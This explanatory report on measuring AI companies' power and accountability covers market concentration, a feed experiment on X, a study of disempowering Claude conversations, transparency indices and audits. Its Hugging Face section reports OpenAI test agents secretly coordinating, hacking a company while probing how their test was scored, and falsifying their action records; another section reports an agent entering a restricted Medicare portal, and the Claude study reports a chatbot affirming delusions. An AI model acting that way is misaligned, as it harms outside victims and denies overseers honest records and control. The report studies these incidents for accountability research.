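| Scope | Which actions of the researchers it can affect | Choice of topic, decisions about what to publish |
| Degree | How much it changes the probability of each action | Difference in critical papers between funded labs and similar unfunded ones |
| Cost to the company | What its influence costs | Money and staff time per lab |
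| Cost to the researchers | What complying or refusing costs them | Price of equivalent computing power elsewhere |
| Domain | How many actors it affects | Number of labs that depend on it |

The proposal needs to define the cost to the researchers more clearly. It describes this cost once as what they lose by complying and once as what they lose by refusing. The more they would lose by refusing, the more power the company has, whereas a large loss from complying gives them a reason to resist.

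The index has no scores yet. Its designers have completed only the first of the ten steps in a standard handbook on building indices, setting out a theory. For the next steps, they recommend the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and then answer again, until their views settle. Anonymity is useful because a charity worker might otherwise defer to a technology executive.

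A single score combining the dimensions would depend heavily on their weights. Suppose a company scores 9 out of 10 for bases and 2 for means, while a government scores 3 and 8. With equal weights, both average 5.5. If bases count for 60%, the company leads by 6.2 to 5.0, and if means count for 60%, the government leads by 6.0 to 4.8. The designers therefore want to publish a separate score for each dimension and a written report, much as existing indices of AI developers' transparency do.

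They also warn against treating resources as power. Yet their own early conclusion, that technology companies are gaining power over the other groups, rests on cheaper hardware, rising private investment and more capable models. These are all resources, and cheaper hardware might help a university as much as a company. The conclusion may well be right, but it needs evidence that companies used these resources to change what others did.

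Agenda control would be particularly easy to miss. The designers mention counting press releases as a rough indicator of influence over the political agenda, but accept that this would capture only part of that influence. A company that kept an issue out of the news would have no reason to publish a press release about it.

### How many firms does a market really have?

Economists have a much older measure for one base of power, which is a large share of a market. The Herfindahl–Hirschman Index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares:

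HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Four firms with a quarter of the market each give an HHI of 0.25. If one of the four has 70% and the others have 10% each, the HHI is 0.52, because squaring the shares gives large firms more weight. The reciprocal, 1/HHI, is the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same figure. It is 4 in the first market and about 1.9 in the second. American competition authorities multiply the HHI by 10,000 and call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. That threshold is 0.18 on the scale used here, equivalent to between five and six equal-sized firms.

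Two recent sources reach very different results for AI hardware. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses public documents to record which organisations supply, fund, own or work with one another. The researchers started from 36 model developers and searched Google for each one's deals and partnerships, month by month from November 2022. A language model then extracted relationships from more than 13,000 documents. Of the 50 relationships the researchers checked by hand, 45 were correct, four had sources they could no longer check, and one described a completed deal as a proposal.

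Cen and colleagues calculated an HHI from each company's share of the documented relationships instead of its market share. For computing power and hardware, the HHI was 0.054, equivalent to about 18 firms with equal shares.

The OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, in 2023. Nvidia's share alone adds 0.9², or 0.81, to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of firms' squared market shares. Even if a single rival had the other 10%, the HHI would be only 0.82. The GPU market was therefore about as concentrated as one with 1.2 equal firms (1/0.82).

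### Why the answers differ

The gap arises mainly because a count of relationships ignores their size. Cen and colleagues count relationships of the same type between the same two companies at most once a month. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, planned to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia's chips in 2026. A completed deal of that size would count no more than a start-up's order for a few machines.

The map also includes buyers. Its hardware section contains 740 companies, most of which don't make chips. Suppose one company is the only seller of a chip and has one contract with each of 100 customers. If every contract counts once for each side, the seller has 100 of the 200 entries and each customer has one. The HHI is then:

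0.5² + 100 × 0.005² = 0.2525

This suggests a market with four equal firms, although customers can buy from only one. Counting both sides may be reasonable in a study of how companies are connected, but the result isn't a market share.

The two figures also cover slightly different things. The map's hardware category includes cloud computing and several stages of chip-making as well as GPUs, and covers almost four years instead of one. The map's documents are mostly in English and leave out private deals. The Nvidia figure is much more useful for a company that needed AI chips in 2023 and wanted to know whether it had alternatives. Cen and colleagues expect that weighting companies by revenue would give a higher HHI.

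They nevertheless call the network highly concentrated, because 18 is small compared with 740. Competition authorities use a different standard, under which 0.054 is far below the threshold. The comparison with 740 also depends on how many minor companies the search finds. If the researchers added a thousand companies with one contract each, the HHI would barely change but the network would look even more unequal.

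The same problem affects their claim that concentration is rising. The Gini coefficient (0 when all companies have equal shares, close to 1 when one has nearly everything) and the share of relationships held by the top 10% of companies both support it. But 1/HHI has also tended to rise, which means the relationships are spread over a larger effective number of companies.

In an invented example, a market begins with five equal firms, so its Gini coefficient is 0 and its 1/HHI is 5. Later, ten firms have 9% each and another hundred share the last 10%. The Gini coefficient has risen to about 0.81 and 1/HHI to about 12. The market is much more unequal, but customers have more large suppliers to choose from.

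The map is more useful for finding dependencies. Counting relationships alone would miss the importance of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures chips for Nvidia and others. TSMC isn't among the 15 companies with the most relationships, a list that Google leads, but it came first when Cen and colleagues ranked companies by how far they are from the final user, using a method that follows the direction of supply.

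### Concentration from chatbots to gallium

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculates the HHI from market shares at several stages of the supply chain. The figures below are the results converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Stage | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| Use of leading AI models | 0.115 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 0.141 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | 0.417 | 2.4 |
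| Advanced chip packaging | 0.810 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 1.000 | 1.0 |

The figure for models is the least certain. It comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models, so it leaves out people who use ChatGPT or another chatbot directly. The overall pattern is more convincing because the supply-chain map, which uses a very different method, also shows higher concentration in hardware (0.054) than in models (0.036).

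The choice of unit can matter even more than the choice of data. Akimitsu's count of the leading models each developer released in 2025 gives an HHI of about 0.05. A count by country for the first seven months of 2026 gives 0.55, because almost all the developers are in the United States or China. The first figure would matter more to a start-up choosing a supplier, and the second to a government worried about foreign control.

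Economists warn against inferring power directly from any of these numbers. Akimitsu summarises articles from 2019 by Carl Shapiro, Steven Berry and colleagues, and Chad Syverson. Shapiro argues that a firm may have a large market share because it is more efficient, and that researchers have to find out why concentration rose. If customers can leave easily, a firm with 90% of the market may lose most of them when it raises its price.

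A supplier of a minor input can also have a lot of power. Gallium is a metal used in some chips, and China produces about 99% of the world's supply in its basic form. If gallium makes up 0.1% of a chip's cost, a 50% rise in its price adds only about 0.05% to that cost. But without gallium, the manufacturer can't make the chip. China began requiring export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024. In the power index's terms, the near-monopoly was the base and the ban was the means. The effect on American buyers would be the degree, which an HHI cannot measure.

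### Do AI companies have to compete?

The OECD looked at how often the leading model developers overtake one another, rather than at how many firms there are. It plotted models by quality and price, and marked the cheapest at each level of quality. The number of developers with at least one of these models rose from two to eight in three years. Most held their position for only a few months before a rival displaced them. Adjusted for quality, the price of using language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026.

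This is good evidence that no developer could charge whatever it liked. It is weaker evidence about market share, because the frontier shows what companies offer, not what customers buy. A developer could fall behind and still keep customers who have built their software around its model. Customers' bills can also rise when prices fall. If the price of each unit of text falls by 80% and an AI agent uses ten times as much text as a chatbot, the cost of a task doubles.

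The OECD still describes the model market as highly oligopolistic, meaning a few firms dominate it, and expects the risks to competition to grow. Three providers had 74% of the world cloud market in 2023, and companies that own both cloud services and models can favour their own products. The OECD leaves open whether concentration in chips and cloud computing harms competition, because that depends on how the companies behave.

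Price competition is also a weak indicator of influence over users. Eight companies could compete fiercely by building chatbots that flatter people, which would lower prices without reducing the flattery.

### Seven weeks with X's algorithm

In 2023, users of the social network X could choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed reordered these posts, hid some of them and added posts from other accounts. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that used this choice and was run without X's cooperation.

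The survey company YouGov recruited active X users in the United States. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. A total of 4,965 people completed surveys before and after. Before the experiment, 76% had used the algorithmic feed, X's default.

Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm moved in a conservative direction:

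| | Stayed on chronological feed | Switched to algorithm | Difference (95% range, percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 0.8 to 10.2 |
| Expressed anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 1.8 to 13.0 |
| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 0.5 to 7.0 |

Because people were randomly assigned to switch or not, each difference estimates Dahl's amount of power for one opinion or action. For the Trump investigations, the estimate is about 0.055. The ranges are wide, partly because only about 1,200 people in the final sample had started on the chronological feed. The combined measure of opinions on policy and current events, which is more reliable, shifted by 0.12 standard deviations (95% range 0.04 to 0.21). The algorithm had no detectable effect on which party people supported or how much they disliked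 the other one.

Switching the algorithm off did not reverse the change in opinions. Among people who had started on the algorithmic feed, those who moved to the chronological one ended up with almost the same opinions as those who stayed. Three times as many people had started on the algorithmic feed as on the chronological one, so a small sample doesn't explain the lack of an effect.

The researchers found a likely reason in what people saw and whom they followed. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in each feed for several hundred participants. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while posts from news organisations made up 11.3% and 26.7% respectively. People who switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists, and would still see those activists' posts if they later returned to the chronological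 feed. Someone who had used the algorithmic feed for years would already have been following such accounts when the experiment began.

This could explain why academics working with Meta found no detectable effect on political attitudes in 2020 when they replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. Their study only switched the algorithm off, and the X experiment also found no effect from doing that. The Meta result therefore doesn't show that feeds have no political influence. To measure how a feed influences people, researchers need to include some who haven't used it yet.

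The difference between switching on and switching off may also reflect who had chosen each feed. People who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, more likely to have a degree and more interested in news. Gauthier and colleagues got much the same results after adjusting for such characteristics, but these people may also have differed in ways the survey didn't cover. For example, someone who likes to control what they see might react more strongly to losing that control.

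The researchers worked without X's cooperation, so the company had no say in the study, but this also made their data poorer. Most participants had to report for themselves which feed they had used, and about 85% said they had mostly or always kept to the assigned one. Meta's cooperation allowed a much larger study, though outsiders may reasonably wonder whether a platform behaves normally while it is helping to test itself.

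The experiment also doesn't show that anyone at X wanted these effects. It took place about a year before Elon Musk, X's owner, endorsed Trump, and an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, before Musk bought the company. Posts in the algorithmic feed had almost five times as many likes, so the software may have promoted whatever held people's attention. Some definitions of power, including the one the power index adopts from Dahl's later work, require the influence to match what the powerful actor wants. By that standard, the experiment measured an effect that X's owner could exploit, but showing power would also require evidence of the owner's aims.

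### Handing decisions to Claude

A chatbot can influence someone more directly than a feed because it answers their questions and writes their messages. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of such influence in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They consider people disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values.

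A transcript rarely reveals a person's values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this to visiting a doctor, who controls the patient's access to medicine and much of what the patient knows about the illness. This dependence could harm the patient, but usually doesn't if the doctor acts in the patient's interest.

An AI model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as technical requests. A more capable model then rated the potential for each kind of harm in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe, and looked for evidence that the harm had occurred, such as a user expressing regret.

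| Area | What a severe rating means | Conversations with signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user routinely leaves moral judgements to Claude | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many parts of life | 0.018% |

Severe potential to distort beliefs was the most common of the three, appearing in roughly one in 1,300 conversations, according to Anthropic's summary. In some of these conversations, Claude agreed that colleagues or government agencies were secretly following the user. In others, people asked Claude what to write to a partner or relative, sent the message and then regretted it because it didn't sound like them.

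The risk varied a lot by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up around 40% of all use. An average over all conversations therefore understates the risk for people who seek personal advice.

Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. This assumes that its users and answers resemble Claude's and that the ratings are accurate. Accuracy matters a great deal here because severe cases are so rare. The severe rate of 0.076% represents about 1,140 of the 1.5 million conversations. If the model wrongly rated just one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, about 750 of those cases, or two thirds, would be false.

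The researchers compared the model's ratings with human ones, and more than 95% were within one level of each other. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model that rated every conversation as mild would be within one level of every human rating except severe. The study is more convincing about which subjects carry the most risk than about the exact rates, and the researchers say it can't provide precise estimates.

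### When people like being influenced

Sharma and colleagues also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment were more likely than average to get a thumbs up, whether the potential concerned beliefs, value judgements or actions. Ratings were well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

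Lukes's theory would predict this difficulty. A company that surveyed its users would find many of the affected people satisfied, and training its next model on their ratings might make the problem worse. To test this, the researchers used a preference model, which scores answers during training according to what people are likely to prefer. They wrote 360 prompts designed to get Claude to take over a user's judgement, generated up to 32 answers to each and selected the ones that the preference model scored highest. The selection didn't much change how common disempowering answers were, so the training signal didn't strongly encourage the problem, but it didn't correct it either.

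In the rated conversations, potential disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Anthropic had released new models shortly before, but the increase took several months, and the researchers couldn't identify its cause. As models make fewer simple mistakes, people may have less reason to rate technical answers, which would leave a larger share of ratings from personal conversations. But the rise also occurred within the riskiest subjects, so this shift doesn't fully explain it.

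Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Claude models did the filtering and the rating. A model might miss the same things as the system it is judging, including the kind of flattery that it would produce itself. But the study reports several things that a company might prefer to keep quiet, including the rise over time. The team also published its instructions to the rating model, so other companies could repeat the analysis on their own chatbots. Outsiders can't repeat it on the same conversations, because Anthropic keeps them private.

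Anthropic has piloted another arrangement, in which outside researchers chose the questions and designed the studies while the company provided data. Anthropic says it could review the results only for users' privacy, information that might help people break its rules, confidential information and accuracy, and that the researchers could publish inconvenient findings. This gives researchers more independence than joint authorship does. Still, the company decides who gets the data, and its right to review accuracy could be broad if the two sides disagreed about what the data meant.

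Independent researchers would still need a comparison group. The Claude study doesn't show what its users would have believed or done without a chatbot, and some might have got the same encouragement from a friend or an online forum. It also examined each conversation separately, so it couldn't show whether users later regretted their decisions. An experiment like the one on X could help with both problems. Researchers could randomly assign some consenting users to a version of Claude that asks for their judgement before it gives its own, then ask all participants several weeks later what they had done and whether they still agreed with it.

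## What is an accountability gap, and how can one be detected?

An accountability gap is a harm that nobody can make anyone explain, answer for or remedy. The experiment on X and the study of Claude measured how a company's system influences people, but not whether anyone can make the company answer for that influence. A regulator may never act because it lacks the power or because it has chosen not to use it, and only a lack of power is a gap. To detect a gap, researchers therefore have to look at what each body can do as well as what it has done.

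### Someone to answer to

Much academic work uses a definition of accountability that Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, published in 2007. He defined it as a relationship in which an actor explains its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a parliament. The forum then passes judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) illustrates these parts with Magna Carta, which King John of England accepted in 1215. The charter set up a council of 25 barons, any four of whom could bring the king a complaint and demand redress. If he refused, the council could use force. The charter included all the parts, but the pope annulled it within three months at John's request, which shows that a forum's written powers are only useful if the actor can't easily escape them.

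Kun adds that the actor should then change its behaviour. A company that treats fines as a routine cost has faced consequences, but the next person it deals with is no better off. Kun sometimes describes the AI itself as the actor. A chatbot can produce an explanation, but it can't pay compensation or lose a licence, so the organisation that builds or runs it has to be accountable for it.

In Thorpe, this relationship could fail at several points. The software company keeps its formula secret, so nobody can check its explanation. An ombudsman for local government may have no authority over a private supplier. A tribunal may be able to restore one family's payment but not change the threshold that stopped it.

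### Four barriers from 1996

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability for computer failures. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987.

Nissenbaum called the first barrier the problem of "many hands". Programmers, testers, managers and hospital staff all contributed to the overdoses, and none of them controlled the whole system. Cen and colleagues' map of AI supply chains shows that AI systems can involve even more organisations.

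Another barrier is the belief that all software has bugs. If errors are inevitable, nobody seems to be at fault for a particular one. People also use the computer as a scapegoat, as Thorpe's caseworker does by pointing to the score. Finally, software companies claim ownership of their products but disclaim liability in their licences for the damage those products cause.

In 2022 Nissenbaum and three co-authors argued that machine learning raises these barriers. Developers expect a statistical model to be wrong sometimes, so they can describe a wrong decision as part of its normal error rate. Thorpe's supplier could say this about all 350 honest households.

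### Blaming the nearest person

When many people share responsibility, the blame may fall on whoever was closest to the accident. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. In both cases, much of the blame went to operators or pilots who had limited control over the automated systems. Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame and so protect the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

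A self-driving test car run by Uber killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The operator, who had been looking at a phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

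The operator shared responsibility for this death, so the issue is how the consequences were divided. Elish's detailed histories of famous accidents show how blame can shift to an operator, but not how often it does. To look for such shifts elsewhere, a researcher can list everyone who could have prevented a harm and compare the list with those who faced consequences. If Thorpe dismissed a caseworker over a wrongly stopped payment, the researcher would check what happened to the managers who set the threshold and hired only two caseworkers.

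### What can researchers observe?

Each part of Bovens's definition suggests something to record, though every record can mislead.

| Part | What to record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who could have prevented the harm | A contract may call a score "advice" when staff always follow it |
| Explanation | What the organisation discloses, and how soon it tells affected people | A long document may leave out the harm |
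| Forum | Who may investigate, and whether they can demand records | A body may have powers that it never uses |
| Judgment | How many people appeal, and how many succeed | Many people give up before appealing |
| Consequences | Who pays, and whether the system changes | The organisation may pass the cost on |

The success rate of appeals is especially easy to misread. In Thorpe, all 150 honest claimants who appeal win, and so do all ten in Marley. Both towns have a success rate of 100%. But Thorpe wrongly stopped payments to 350 households, so only 43% of them got their money back:

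150 / 350 ≈ 0.43

KFF, an American health policy organisation, found a similar pattern in private Medicare plans, which mainly insure older Americans. In 2023 insurers fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval of treatment. Patients and doctors appealed against 11.7% of these refusals, and 81.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part, so appeals changed fewer than one in ten refusals. These figures cover all refusals, whether or not software played a part. The success rate may not apply to the refusals that weren't appealed, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. An auditor would have to review a random sample of unchallenged refusals to find out how many were wrong.

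### A hundred questions for AI companies

Researchers have measured disclosure more systematically than any other part of AI companies' accountability. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on what they publish about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) assessed 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, giving one point for each indicator a company met.

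Thirty-four of the indicators concern the data, computing power and other resources that go into a model. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its risks and how the company tested them. The other 36 concern its use, including who uses it and how the company enforces its rules.

Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers gathered public information about the other six. Two researchers scored each indicator separately, agreed 89.4% of the time, and settled their disagreements by discussion. Companies could contest their scores or publish more information, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

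IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies were especially secretive about their training data, their computing power and how people use their models. No company published detailed figures on how much people used its main model, which makes it hard for outsiders to turn a count of harms into a rate.

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, but the two editions used different indicators. Only nine stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made some of the others stricter. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), lists the drop first among its findings.

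The companies changed too. Five of the 14 companies or groups in the 2024 edition dropped out, and they had averaged about 63. The four newcomers averaged about 22. The published scores for companies that appear in both editions give a different picture:

| Companies | Average in 2024 | Average in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All those in each edition | 58 | 41 | −17 |
| The nine in both editions | 55 | 49 | −6 |
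| The seven that wrote their own report both times | 56 | 54 | −2 |

About 11 of the 17 points therefore come from the change in companies. The last row matters because companies that write their own reports can reveal facts that outsiders would never find. Its average change is small, but some companies' scores changed a lot. IBM gained 31 points and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, gained 16. The other five all lost points, including Meta, which fell by 29, and OpenAI, which fell by 14.

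Information that companies stopped publishing is better evidence of a decline than the averages. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data and OpenAI named its computing supplier, but neither company did so in 2025. Wan and colleagues chose these examples, so the examples show that some companies became more secretive, but not how much the industry changed. The 2025 edition is still the latest.

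### Is disclosure a fair proxy for accountability?

A forum can't judge conduct it knows nothing about, so a very low score is a warning sign. The index also gets companies to reveal more, and in 2024 they published new information relevant to 16.6 indicators on average.

A high score is much weaker evidence, because a company earns most points for describing what it does, whether or not it does it well. A company can earn a point by publishing a policy to protect whistleblowers even if its staff are too frightened to use it. In the 2025 edition, a company can also earn some points by saying it lacks a piece of information and naming the supplier that has it. This helps with the problem of many hands, since an investigator learns whom to ask, but the information may stay secret.

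The index has little on judgment and consequences. Three of its 100 indicators form an accountability category, which covers whether a company discloses a body that reviews models before release, a whistleblower policy and its commitments to governments. Earlier editions also had indicators on whether companies justified decisions to enforce their usage rules and whether they let users appeal. The 2025 edition replaced those with indicators on how often companies enforce their rules and how the rules vary by region.

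Disclosure may also be a result of accountability. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, the three top scorers, all sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want more information because they take on some of a model's risks. These customers can also impose consequences by taking their money elsewhere. Thorpe's claimants have no such choice, and the index would not show whether they could get a wrong decision reversed.

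In 2025, OpenAI earned five of the index's seven points for monitoring models after release (71%, compared with an average of 43%). Two incidents the following summer raised doubts about how well its monitoring worked in practice, which the index doesn't measure. One company's case isn't enough to show that the index is a poor predictor in general.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. About 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concludes that the attack grew out of attempts to discover how OpenAI scored the test.

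Two people from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated at OpenAI's invitation and wrote the report. They had planned to spend two days at the company's offices, but after they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total. They began with about 285 records of agents' actions and reasoning and ended with about 1,300. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

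The public learned much more from this inquiry than it would have from a press release. But OpenAI chose the dates it covered and had the right to redact the report. The researchers say the redactions left out nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. OpenAI also added one of the seven agreed questions, about whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

None of the seven questions covered whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how far the break-in went or whether the company's planned remedies would work. A forum would need to know these things to judge OpenAI's conduct. The inquiry also did not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

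There were so many records that the researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although it was one of the two models involved in the attack. They found no sign that its analysis was deliberately misleading, but they couldn't rule this out.

Wijk and colleagues knew that harsh findings might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and they say this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions and call the exercise an excellent precedent. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, criticises OpenAI's terms and calls for investigators with the access and editorial independence of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

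The NTSB can demand evidence, and it can publish its findings without a company's permission. It can't punish anyone, though, and the Uber case shows that even a thorough investigation doesn't settle who bears the consequences. METR also wants broader inquiries, and according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, a full one would trace the behaviour to its causes in training and check whether the developer's remedies addressed them. That could take weeks or months.

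### Why California's reporting rule did not apply

In SB 53, California's law on serious AI incidents, lawmakers call timely reporting "essential" for keeping authorities informed of emerging risks (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that large developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or sooner if someone is in imminent danger. O'Melveny, another law firm, notes that the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

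Goyal and colleagues report that the break-in did not trigger this duty. Most parts of the law's definition require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and nobody was hurt. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls, except in an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour. A test of hacking skill is arguably not such an evaluation, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents had tried to falsify records of their own actions. But the incident must also show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

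OpenAI could therefore have told California nothing without breaking this law. The accountability gap isn't complete, because other laws still apply and a state or Hugging Face itself can take OpenAI to court. But authorities may depend on the victim to learn of such an incident early. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation, who said OpenAI noticed the attack only after the threat had been contained and the FBI alerted.

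### Twelve weeks to tell Australia

In June 2026 an OpenAI research model entered a restricted website for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the model accessed both public and non-public files. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026), the access occurred on 18 June and OpenAI notified the responsible government agency on 10 September, 84 days later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach "fundamentally unacceptable" and complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026).

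OpenAI replied that its review had found no evidence that the model reached patient records, and that it had notified officials after discovering the activity (Compton, 2026, *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website*). If the review's finding is correct, the harm to patients was probably small, but Australia would need the underlying logs to check the finding. The finding also doesn't explain the delay, and the reply gives the order of the discovery and the notification but not the time between them.

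An investigator should separate the time a company takes to discover an incident from the time it then takes to tell those affected. If OpenAI had discovered the access on 9 September, its monitoring would have missed it for 12 weeks, but its notice would have been prompt. If it had known in June, it would have withheld the news for most of the summer. Under a rule like California's, which sets a deadline of 15 days from discovery, only the second case would be a violation, although Australia would have waited equally long in both.

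The Australian government is a forum in this case because it can question OpenAI in public and was still investigating in September. It also has to answer for its own conduct. The public learned of the breach about two weeks after the government did, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays within the government as well.

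## Do required audits and impact assessments hold anyone to account?

Australia could question OpenAI about the Medicare breach only after the company reported it. Some laws are meant to prompt scrutiny earlier by requiring organisations to audit a system or assess its likely effects. An audit gives a regulator or the public something to judge, but the organisation may carry on as before. Researchers have to look at what happened after the audit to find out how often anything changes.

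### What happened after hundreds of audits

Birhane and colleagues made the broadest attempt to find out whether audits have consequences. They took 341 academic studies, along with audits from outside academia, and searched reports and news stories for documented consequences, such as a fine, a lawsuit or a change to the product. Their definition was broad enough that press coverage of a neglected harm could count.

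The consequences of academic audits were often unclear, and few of these studies demanded any. Among abstracts of studies that audited a product, model or algorithm, 32.5% mentioned bias but only 14% mentioned accountability.

Journalists' audits had the most visible effects. Investigations by ProPublica and The Markup prompted regulators to act, and the US Department of Justice required Facebook to stop using one of its targeting tools for housing adverts. Campaigners often went to court. The American Civil Liberties Union, for example, won an order that stopped Idaho from using an algorithm to cut support for people with developmental disabilities.

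Auditors whose work led to change tended to name a company or product and demand something specific. Their relationship with the people affected also mattered. Birhane and colleagues think these factors matter more than whether the audit took place before or after launch, or whether the auditor had a contract with the company.

The comparison probably makes the journalists look better than they are. The team collected every academic audit it could find in its chosen venues, but looked at only two prominent newsrooms and six well-known campaign groups. The sample would not include a local paper's investigation that everyone ignored.

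It is also hard to say which audit or campaign caused a change. Birhane and colleagues credit Foxglove, a British legal non-profit, with getting the government to drop the algorithm that set A-level grades in 2020. But the algorithm had lowered about 40% of the grades that teachers in England recommended, and pupils were protesting outside the Department for Education. The government might have dropped it without a legal challenge.

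### Gender Shades

Researchers retested the products examined in one academic audit, *Gender Shades* (2018). For the original audit, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells Face++. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries to check how often the software correctly identified a face as a man's or a woman's. The products were wrong about fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men, but between 21% and 35% of darker-skinned women.

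In August 2018 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and added two companies that the first audit had not covered. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women:

| | First audit (2017 tests) | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

Amazon and Kairos make a rough comparison group. Their errors were about as high as the other three companies' had been before the audit, which suggests that the industry as a whole wasn't improving at the same rate. The audit probably prompted much of the change. But the audited companies weren't a random sample, and some may already have been planning better versions.

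The improvement was also limited to what the audit had measured. In January 2020 police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after facial recognition software wrongly matched his photograph to video of a shoplifter. *Gender Shades* had tested how well software guessed a person's gender, but not how well it identified them. Police might also use the software more often if it became more accurate, and some of the people it identifies would not want that.

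In June 2020 IBM announced that it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon paused police use of its software, and Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to American police until there was a federal law regulating it. The audits had given campaigners strong evidence, but more than two years had passed since the first one. The protests over the police killing of George Floyd probably explain why all three companies acted that month.

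### An audit law that few employers appear to follow

No law required the *Gender Shades* audit, but New York City's Local Law 144 requires audits of software that employers use to screen applicants or choose staff for promotion. The city's detailed rules took effect on 5 July 2023, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law.

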